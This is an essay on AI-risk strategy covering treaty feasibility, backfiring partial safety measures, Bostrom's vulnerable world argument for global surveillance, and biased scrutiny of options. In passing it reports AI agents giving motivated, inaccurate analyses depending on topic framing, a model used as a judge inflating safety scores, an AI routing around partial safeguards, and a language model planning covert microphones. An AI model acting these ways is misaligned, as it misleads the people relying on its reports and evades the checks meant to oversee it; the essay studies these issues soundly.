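Lawford-Smith thinks feasibility is usually a matter of degree. She defines it as

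> the probability of the outcome, given the best action open to the agent

Soft constraints, such as an economic system, a culture or other people's unwillingness, lower this probability without reducing it to zero. The agent's own unwillingness does not count as one. Letting North Koreans emigrate to Australia is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un, who could lift the restrictions, but hardly feasible for Australia, which cannot make him do so. Likewise, campaigners can cite a president's opposition as an obstacle to an AI treaty, but the president cannot.

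*Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* contains the objection that this definition assumes the agents will try, and so overlooks whatever stops them from trying. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, answers that people use feasibility claims for several purposes. To decide whether someone deserves blame, we should ask what would have happened if they had tried. To choose a strategy, we also have to ask how likely the people involved are to try. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of negotiating seriously over a treaty, and a 30% chance of agreeing on one if they do. The chance of an agreement is then 3%. Someone with no influence over the governments should plan on that figure, but someone who could double the chance of serious negotiations could raise the chance of an agreement to 6%.

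A low chance of success is not enough to rule an option out. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, warns against using a fixed threshold to turn degrees of feasibility into a yes or no. He imagines a killer who will murder someone's son unless the parent draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. The chance is one in 52, but the parent must still draw if nothing else can be done. Similarly, an AI treaty with a 2% chance of success is worth pursuing if there is no alternative, but may not be if it would take people away from a plan with a better chance.

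A judgement that an option is politically impossible can also go out of date. In 1988, 12.6% of Americans supported same-sex marriage. Support had reached 54.9% by 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide the following year. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, uses this case against the philosopher David Wiens, who holds that an outcome people can reach later was feasible all along by a complicated route. Silva replies that legalisation had little chance in the 1980s and became likely only as opinions changed and younger people replaced older ones.

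That took over 25 years, which is too slow for someone who expects an AI disaster within five. Faster change usually needs an event, such as the release of ChatGPT, after which MIRI's staff found officials more receptive than expected. So "no treaty before 2030" and "no treaty before 2030 even after an AI kills a thousand people" are separate forecasts, and evidence for the first may barely support the second.

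Some obstacles last a long time. Silva notes that other rich countries run fairer and cheaper health systems than the United States, and that political culture and vested interests, not a lack of resources, prevent US reform. Lawford-Smith mentions ending global poverty and making the world carbon neutral, where every country could take useful steps but success depends on many others doing the same. A judgment that an option is impossible probably goes out of date soonest when the main obstacle is public opinion, and holds longest when powerful groups would lose by the change or each government waits for the rest. A worldwide halt faces both powerful groups that would lose by it and governments that wait for one another.

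Delaying a measure can sometimes overcome present opposition to it. Silva discusses "sunrise" laws, which legislators pass now but which take effect years later, when those who would have fought them have less to lose. Similarly, under the Off Switch proposal from Barnett and Scher, governments would build the means to halt AI before deciding to halt it. Silva admits that nobody can judge what will be feasible in 500 years, but this ignorance is no reason to assume that a particular measure will be. Defenders of milder measures therefore need to do more than point out that politics can change.

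Carey points out that too much pessimism can lead people to settle for a worse outcome, and that the route they take may then close off better ones. For example, if every expert tells a government that a treaty is impossible, the government may never open talks.

### When partial measures do harm

Proponents of drastic options have a serious reply to the arithmetic of combinations: a partial measure can be worse than nothing if it makes people feel safe. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. He gave three reasons. One fault, such as a guard who helps the thieves, can defeat the whole system. Guards may rely on one another and do less. Managers who feel protected may take more risks. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare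 parts in a machine, affect one another's performance. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

AI checkers can create false confidence. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that added such a judge could get a better safety score without making its product safer.

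A measure that halves the danger of each AI system does net harm if it leads companies to deploy more than twice as many equally dangerous systems. A package that removes 87.5% of the danger would do net harm only if it led them to deploy more than eight times as many.

A weak measure can also make a stronger one less likely to pass. Suppose a strong law would remove 95% of the risk and has a 60% chance of passing, for an average reduction of 57%. A weak law that legislators could pass today would remove 50%. If the weak law stayed in force until the strong one replaced it, it would do net harm only if it cut the strong law's chance of passing from 60% to below about 16%. Anyone who argues that weak laws make people complacent therefore needs to estimate how much they lower the chance of passing strong ones.

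The reply is different when a single failure would be fatal, since nobody could learn from it and try again. This makes a partial measure insufficient but not harmful. If the risk of extinction is 20% a year, cutting it to 10% raises the chance of surviving five years from 33% to 59%, but raises the chance of surviving thirty years only from about 0.1% to 4%. The measure is therefore valuable if something better will arrive within five years, but nearly worthless if nothing better ever arrives.

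The calculation also assumes that a danger must get past every measure in turn. If each measure instead blocks a separate route to disaster, an AI that looks for unblocked routes can use whichever remain, so blocking half of them may remove almost none of the risk.

The objection to a partial measure holds when the measure leads people to take on more danger than it removes, or when it prevents them from adopting something better. Partial protection may achieve very little if one failure is fatal and no lasting solution is coming, or if an intelligent opponent can get around it. But it does no harm unless it also has one of those two effects.

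### A procedure for a fair elimination

Anyone who wants to argue by elimination can guard against these mistakes by keeping a written record, in four steps:

1. **State the threshold in advance.** Before looking at any option, write down how much risk may remain, over what period, and what costs are acceptable. Apply the same threshold to the drastic option. If nothing passes, compare the options' chances and costs instead of adopting whichever came last.
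2. **Test combinations.** Ten measures give 45 pairs and 1,023 possible packages, so start with measures that would fail for different reasons. For each package, name the shared causes that could defeat it, and ask whether its parts are layers or locks on separate doors.
3. **Date each feasibility claim.** Say who would refuse, until when, and which events the forecast allows for. Give a probability, and keep the chance that people will agree separate from the chance that the measure will work if they do.
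4. **Say what would revive the option.** Name the discovery, election, accident or change in price that would put it back on the list, and choose a date to look again.

An entry for a treaty might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The option of a treaty limiting large training runs was rejected in December 2026 because the United States and China are unlikely to sign one before 2029 (5% chance). If they signed and allowed inspections, the treaty would remove about 60% of the risk. The option should be reconsidered if either government proposes talks, if inspectors find a reliable way to detect hidden data centres, or in June 2027.

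A critic can dispute any figure in this entry, and the author cannot later cite the entry as proof that treaties do not work. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, and policies should be kept in reserve for the same reason. If nobody has drafted the treaty or trained inspectors by the time the two governments are willing to sign, it may be too late to use the option.

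## The argument for global surveillance

Bostrom documents much of what a fair argument by elimination requires. He defines the disaster he wants to prevent, lists the possible responses and explains why he sets most of them aside. This makes his argument easier to check than the one for pivotal acts in *AGI Ruin*.

### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

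His main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But suppose a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have asked other physicists to keep quiet, but someone would have rediscovered the method. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world, so sooner or later people would have started destroying cities.

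What leaves the world exposed to such inventions, according to Bostrom, is its "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

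The 15% death toll in his definition of devastation is, by his figures, more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 flu pandemic combined.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people cause a disaster by accident | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, in some cases |
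| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Much stronger policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain an incentive to cause mass destruction | Whoever launches nuclear missiles first survives almost unharmed | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | A far more sensitive climate, which warms by 15°C | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |

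### How Bostrom narrows the options

According to the hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely if technology keeps advancing and the semi-anarchic condition persists. Bostrom finds four routes to stability by changing these conditions one at a time: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, making policing extremely effective, or establishing effective global governance. The list is complete by construction, because anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to change at least one of these conditions to escape devastation.

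He thinks restricting technology in general is hopeless. He uses "technology" to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so stopping it completely would end nearly all invention. This would be unrealistic, and so harmful that he would count it as a catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers. But if destruction remains easier than defence, this approach only delays the danger.

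How much a change of motives would help depends on the type of vulnerability. If only a few governments can do the damage, making them more peaceful would help a great deal. Changing motives would help much less if the damage comes from ordinary people who gain by it. Suppose half the world would do something ruinous to save 1% of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1% and 2%.

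For attacks by individuals, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. Devastation would take two attackers if each could kill a billion people, but over a thousand if each could kill a million. He treats each tenfold step in the number needed as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. On a scale of tenfold steps, that gap is 0.3 of a step wide, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.30. The chance that the number needed falls in the gap is 0.3/3, or 10%, if it could lie anywhere within three steps, and 5% if it could lie anywhere within six.

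These figures assume there are enough attackers to cause devastation almost anywhere in the range. If there are so few that they could cause it only in the most dangerous third of cases, the risk is 33%, and halving their number still removes up to 10 percentage points, almost a third of the danger. Changing motives may therefore be worth more than his estimate suggests.

He then argues that several specific countermeasures are not general solutions. Governments could keep dangerous information secret, but scientists elsewhere might rediscover it. They could restrict materials, but this fails if the materials are already widely available. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Extra caution and risk assessment by one developer do little if others rush ahead.

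This leaves policing and global governance. To stop an attack that one person can prepare at home, a state would have to see the preparations. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, he writes, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. He uses the $140 to illustrate an affordable price and does not estimate the actual cost.

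He thinks global governance is necessary because policing does not restrain states themselves, and because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could endanger everyone else.

### What the elimination establishes

Bostrom rejects the specific countermeasures only as general solutions. He leaves open how well a combination of them would work against the most likely dangers.

The options he keeps do not fully meet his standard either. He says only that together they would stabilise "most vulnerabilities". In a type-0 case, well-coordinated people would still go ahead because they would wrongly believe the benefits outweighed the risks, and a world government could make this mistake for everyone.

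Surveillance would also have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Surveillance that stopped 99% of 8,000 attackers would leave 80, a reduction of two tenfold steps. By the reasoning behind the 5% and 10% figures, this would cut the risk by one third if the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere in a range of six tenfold steps, and by two thirds if the range were three steps. Bostrom seems to recognise the difficulty, since he asks for "virtually perfect reliability" against a weapon that could kill billions in a single use.

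Bostrom also treats feasibility unevenly. He dismisses a general stop to technological development partly because it is unrealistic, but says he will write little about the difficulties of his last two options. An authority strong enough to make every country monitor its citizens could also make every country close its most dangerous laboratories. If such an authority is possible, selective bans are worth reconsidering, because it would remove the main obstacle to them.

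### Whether the narrow scope is innocent

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he does not assert that it is true. He says he has found a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, which other considerations might outweigh. The reason supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to prevent the very worst failures of cooperation between states.

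In practice he would start with targeted measures. Governments could monitor scientists in certain laboratories and check their backgrounds. A few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so nobody would need their own synthesis machine. He says these measures would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

He also says he will write "almost nothing" about the downsides of his last two options, partly because people already know them well. He does give them a paragraph later, and he warns readers not to infer from his brevity that the objections are weak.

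In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe him as arguing that "extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems" are needed, which an authoritarian state might take over. They object that nobody should assume this risk is acceptable before people with different moral views have discussed it. They also ask who gets to make such recommendations and who gets to choose between them.

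Defenders of Bostrom reply that this misdescribes him, because he analyses surveillance without recommending it all things considered. Ćirković opposes the surveillance proposal but also defends Bostrom on this point in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He thinks the measures Bostrom discusses clearly become more severe only as the threat grows, and he accepts that something like the Panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world.

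The critics answer that policymakers may not read so carefully. The essay appeared in the journal *Global Policy*, and Bostrom repeated its argument in the magazine *Aeon* and in a TED interview. The essay opens with a box of policy implications that includes his claim about worldwide real-time surveillance and mentions targeted measures, but does not mention tyranny.

Bostrom's defenders are right that he repeatedly says he is examining one consideration at a time, and a philosopher may do that. But an argument that sets aside the harms of its remaining options can only show their benefits. Anyone who cites the essay in support of a surveillance law still has to account for the harms, and the box would have been a good place to say so.

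### Options that critics have added

The list of four routes is complete by construction, so anything it seems to omit must be either a neglected version of one of those routes or a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

Cremer and Kemp think that people who study existential risk dismiss bans too quickly. They ask why banning dangerous technologies outright should be harder than slowing some technologies and speeding up others, which requires knowing years ahead which will be dangerous. Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 convention against using weather modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed further research. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since weather control had never worked reliably and states gave up little.

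Bostrom rejects only a general stop to technological development and accepts limited ones, so his options already include bans. But he does not examine how much a set of bans could achieve. Bans would probably work best while a weapon still required rare equipment, and would be almost useless once anyone could make it from household materials.

#### A map of future technologies

Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. He argues that engineers always build on neighbouring technologies, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which and mark the dangerous paths. Making such a map may be like repairing a car, which can seem hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines but not to a mechanic, who knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Patent analysis and expert surveys could help to draw the map.

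The map is a useful addition but not a new route, and Ćirković concedes that it could come under "more risk assessment" on Bostrom's list. It would not stop anyone from building what it showed to be dangerous. Its main value would be early warning. Bostrom wants surveillance in place beforehand because the time between a discovery and an attack could be hours or days. With ten years' notice of a particular danger, governments could prepare a narrower defence.

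Attackers might also use the map to decide where to look. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose sand is magnesium and whose air is carbon dioxide, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, they would realise that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole landscape burning. Discovering this danger would be most of the work of causing it, because starting the fire would then be easy.

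#### Policies against totalitarianism

Ćirković also proposes reducing the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian movements and governments. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death in China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance brings creeping totalitarianism, which produces more attackers and seems to justify still more surveillance.

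This is a version of changing people's motives, but it adds a point about how two of the routes interact. The evidence is thin, mostly general studies of totalitarianism and a novel. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, arose in a democracy. The effect might also be small. If halving the number of attackers removes 5% or 10% of the risk, doubling it adds about as much, whereas stopping 99% of attackers would remove between one and two thirds of the risk. So the vicious circle would not cancel the benefit of excellent surveillance, but it could easily outweigh the benefit of mediocre surveillance, which would achieve nothing if it stopped only half of the attackers while doubling their number.

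#### Defensive technology

Vaccines, better masks and cleaner indoor air could make an engineered virus much less deadly. Bostrom recommends improving disease monitoring, public health and air filters as part of differential technological development, although critics have objected that he overlooks such defences. He doubts only that defences will always keep up with new threats.

His defenders add that if masks and vaccines would keep a virus from devastating civilisation, then the virus was never a black ball. Good defences are therefore evidence that the world is less vulnerable, not that people could survive a vulnerable world without surveillance or global governance. This answers the objection, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the probability that the hypothesis is true.

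Some enthusiasts for progress go further and recommend inventing everything faster. If each dangerous technology has an antidote, they argue, faster progress shortens the wait between the two. Suppose a weapon would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 14. Doubling the speed of research would bring them in years 5 and 7, shrinking the gap from four years to two. But suppose it takes another three years to give everyone the antidote, however fast research goes. People would then be exposed for five years instead of seven, but the exposure would start five years sooner, leaving their institutions less time to prepare. An attacker may need to use the weapon only once, while the antidote has to protect people everywhere. Faster progress could still be the better choice if antidotes are common and spread quickly, but the existence of antidotes is not enough to show that it is.

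#### Markets and a better kind of surveillance

Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which technology is extremely unlikely to make ruin almost inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic condition. He thinks many supporters of technology assume without argument that they live in one. He suspects that if the world is vulnerable, there are "other ways out" besides Bostrom's. He names none because he does not yet know which is the most promising, so his suspicion belongs in the catch-all.

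He does suggest changing markets so that people profit from protective technology, for instance by taxing AI companies for the harm they cause. This could help with type-2b dangers, where ordinary incentives lead people to cause the damage, and could pay for better defences. It would not stop someone who wants to destroy a city and does not care about money.

Nielsen also asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic acts while guaranteeing at least as much freedom as people have today. This version of Bostrom's surviving option would be an improvement only if the guarantees held.

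Ćirković mentions another omitted option, settling space, which could let people test risky technologies far from everyone else. This might eventually offer wide protection, but he grants that it is not a near-term prospect.

### What AI had changed by 2026

Surveillance in the twentieth century required many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informers to watch 16 million citizens. Computers later made it cheap to store messages and recordings, but people still had to go through them. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) describes how AI removes this limit, because it can sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is talking about what.

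According to Schneier on Security's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), intelligence officers can now also search video by typing a description, such as two men handing over a bag or a person who has changed clothes several times in a day. A European official whose country uses the technology called it "the holy grail of surveillance". The Panopticon would depend on this kind of software, which interprets what people are doing.

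China has over 600 million cameras. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) recounts the case of Lao Duan, whom the authorities blacklisted after he lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, the city's system recognised his face at a junction and displayed it on a large billboard, with his name, identity number and a message that he was untrustworthy.

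Democracies are building similar tools, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) warns that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian states. beSpacific's *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech* (2026) reports that the US government buys personal data it would face more restrictions on collecting itself, and that Congress is funding AI to analyse data in bulk. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes licence-plate readers that follow drivers across entire states, and "mission creep", in which agencies turn tools built for one purpose into general monitoring. Private individuals can also use AI for surveillance. In an example from *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a language model outlines a network of hidden microphones for an apartment.

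Costs are approaching the range that Bostrom imagined. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, reports that having a Google model analyse video appears to cost roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, watching one person continuously for a year would cost $876. This is about six times Bostrom's $140, and it excludes devices, data transmission and staff. But software could skip the hours when people are asleep, and AI prices have been falling quickly.

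A surveillance system can find a known face or a described action much more easily than it can recognise preparations for a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. Suppose the world has 8,000 would-be attackers, and the system detects 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,920 attackers and about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To reach even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in ten thousand. Officials could clear many of the innocent people after a closer look, but preparations for a weapon that needs only glass, metal and a battery may look like household repairs.

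### Whether surveillance would lead to lasting tyranny

Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and keep it mostly switched off. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future ruler would only have to turn on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and too powerful if the wrong people took control.

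Cremer and Kemp offer historical evidence that governments use threats to gain powers and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still broadly support the country's surveillance network. Emergency powers helped destroy the Weimar Republic. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to expand military secrecy and to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

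These cases show that temporary powers often become permanent, but they don't show that surveillance alone leads to lasting tyranny. Americans, for example, have voted governments out several times since 2001. Nielsen is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical citizen.

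But courts, elections, competitors and foreign governments all limit what these organisations can do. A global authority would have no foreign rivals, and it could watch its domestic opponents. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany, and East Germany's government fell after its citizens began escaping to the West and the Soviet Union declined to rescue it. If a world government controlled every territory, there would be no foreign army to defeat it and nowhere for its citizens to escape to. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology captured such a government, it might be "game over for political progress".

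The main safeguard he proposes is "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. Some of the tools exist. For example, cryptography can let police find the phone numbers that appear on several lists without seeing the rest. But it cannot stop one faction from gaining control of all the independent bodies. Preventing abuse also conflicts with acting quickly, because a system that has to stop an attack within hours cannot wait long for several bodies to agree.

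Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a more reckless one in a crisis unnecessary. The spread of AI surveillance by 2026 partly supports him, since governments are building these systems anyway. But it is a stronger argument for putting safeguards on existing systems than for building a global one. Critics add that a world state would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to stay in power, so it might draw black balls of its own. Bostrom acknowledges a related danger in a note, where he imagines a ruler who has less reason to fear killing his own people because his AI police can crush any revolt.

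His threshold for devastation is set below extinction, which makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but weakens the case for a remedy that could itself be permanent. The survivors of a disaster that killed 15% of humanity could probably rebuild, although the same weapon might strike them again, whereas a worldwide tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end.

Whether global surveillance is the better choice depends on the size of the danger. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it would remove 60% of the risk of devastation but add five percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny. Targeted measures, such as supervising the companies that make DNA, would remove 30% of the risk and add only half a point. If the risk of devastation is 10% and the two outcomes are equally bad, global surveillance is better than doing nothing by 6 − 5 = 1 point, and the targeted measures are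 better by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 points. Global surveillance becomes the better choice once the risk of devastation exceeds 15%, or 30% if lasting tyranny is twice as bad as devastation.

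## Unequal scrutiny of the options

Comparing global surveillance with targeted measures is fair only if people have looked equally hard for the harms of each. In arguments by elimination they often haven't, so the last option left may be the one its supporters tested least rather than the best one.

### How the least tested option survives

Suppose four options are equally good, and every serious review of an option has an independent 30% chance of turning up an objection that looks fatal. An author reviews three of them six times each and her favourite only once. Each rival then has a 12% chance (0.7^6) of surviving, and the favourite has a 70% chance. The chance that the favourite is the only survivor is 48%. If she had reviewed all four options six times, that chance would have been 8%.

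The simplest form of unequal scrutiny is looking harder for objections to the rival options. An author can also demand more proof for the rivals, for example by rejecting a treaty because nobody has shown that it would work, while keeping her own plan because nobody has shown that it would fail. She can assume that governments would carry out the rivals with delays and cheating, but would carry out her own plan as intended. Or she can count only the rivals' downsides, which is a risk in any essay with little discussion of the downsides of the options it keeps, such as Bostrom's on surveillance.

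Readers can easily miss this unequal scrutiny because each objection to the rejected options may be correct. Checking those objections one by one will not reveal the fault, which is that the argument omits objections to the remaining option.

### Evidence that people test unwelcome claims harder

In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*) surveyed 151 Stanford students about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. Students saw each study's result first, then a fuller description with criticisms of its method. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that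 found deterrence 3.1 points higher than that of the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower.

Lord and his colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, because supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty and opponents less. This conclusion has held up less well than their finding of bias in the ratings. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people online and found almost the same bias, with gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents. But everyone in the original experiment had read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show how the evidence affected their views. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people read for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence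 they had received.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and some polarisation when people reported their own change of attitude. Replications that measured attitudes before and after, instead of relying on self-reports, found no polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent. So a supporter of a pivotal act may well underrate good evidence for regulation and still become more favourable to regulation because of it.

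People also scrutinise claims more closely when they would rather not accept them, which psychologists call motivated scepticism. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes two experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992. In one, people put saliva on a paper strip to test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some believed a change of colour would mean they were ill, and others believed it would mean they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People for whom this was bad news waited longer before accepting the result. In the other experiment, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student until they felt able to judge his intelligence. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something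 good.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found the same pattern with arguments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, write that even scientists, including political scientists like themselves, accept welcome results more or less at face value and pick apart unwelcome ones.

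AI systems can behave similarly. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four AI agents the same medical data, in which an exposure raised the risk of cancer, but described the exposure as alcohol, as COVID-19 vaccination or as "X". After running the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one further command on average when the exposure was alcohol, and between four and five when it was a vaccine. It ended up preferring an analysis that wrongly weakened the effect in 6% of the alcohol runs and 66% of the vaccine runs. When Yang reversed the data so that the correct analysis showed no effect, three of the four agents searched longer in the alcohol version. The agents' effort therefore seems to have depended on whether they expected the result, and not just on the subject.

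### The nirvana comparison

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, used the term "nirvana approach" for judging one option as it is and another as it ought to be. He was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private companies would invest too little in invention, and that the government or some other body outside the profit system should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that examining only the companies cannot show whether the government would do better. Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this to a skating judge who watches only the first of two contestants and gives the prize to the second.

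Demsetz wanted people to compare real institutions with one another. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), he also accepts using the ideal as a yardstick, provided people measure every practical alternative against it and choose whichever comes closest.

He thought the nirvana approach led people into three particular errors, and all of them turn up in AI strategy:

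- Assuming that the grass is greener elsewhere. Evidence that companies handle AI recklessly does not show that a government project would handle it well.
- Expecting a free lunch. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost too much, and nobody calls that a failure of mining. An inspection scheme that misses a few small violations may likewise be a good one, if catching them would take ten times as many inspectors.
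- Supposing that people could be different. An author may predict that executives will cut corners under pressure, and then staff a global surveillance authority with patient and honest officials.

Demsetz did not always follow his own advice. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that a paper on property rights that Demsetz published two years before giving it is a perfect example of the nirvana approach, because it claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, mostly gives examples in which people favour government without examining how it would perform. But someone who shows that an AI regulator would be slow and easy to lobby, and concludes that the companies should regulate themselves, has also examined only one of the options.

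### Plans judged step by step and plans judged whole

Unequal detail can have the same effect even when nobody is biased. Suppose a plan has ten necessary steps, each with a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The plan's chance of success is 0.9^10, or 35%. An alternative is described only in a one-page summary, and people who read it give the alternative a 60% chance. Then someone works out what the alternative would involve and finds twelve necessary steps, also at 90% each. The estimate falls to 28%, which is lower than the first plan's 35%.

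The ranking would not flip if the rival had ten steps with a 95% chance of success each, because its overall chance would then be about 60%, as people had guessed. But few people can reliably tell a 90% step from a 95% step in an untried plan, so the more detailed estimate is not necessarily more accurate.

Judgements of a whole plan deserve some distrust because people tend to underestimate how small risks add up. In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, Tversky and Kahneman point out that a nuclear reactor will malfunction if any essential component fails, so the overall risk can be high even when each component is very reliable. For this reason, Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends listing a plan's steps, which makes people think through what has to happen.

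Yudkowsky uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, multiplying their probabilities and trusting the tiny result. He gives the example of a forecast from August 2015, in which Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

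Multiplying the stages' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages went well, but people seldom revise the later figures enough. Suppose all ten steps of the first plan depend on the government's competence. Each step has a 98% chance of success if the government is competent and an 82% chance if it isn't. With even odds on competence, each step taken alone has a 90% chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is 48%, not the 35% found by multiplying ten 90% chances together. After nine successes, the chance that the government is competent has risen from 50% to about 83%, so the tenth step has about a 95% chance.

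A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the goal. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, which gives the plan about a 35% chance. If planners could find a way round half of the failures, each step would have a 95% chance and the plan about 60%. Many people are also reluctant to give a step a 98% or 99% chance, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps.

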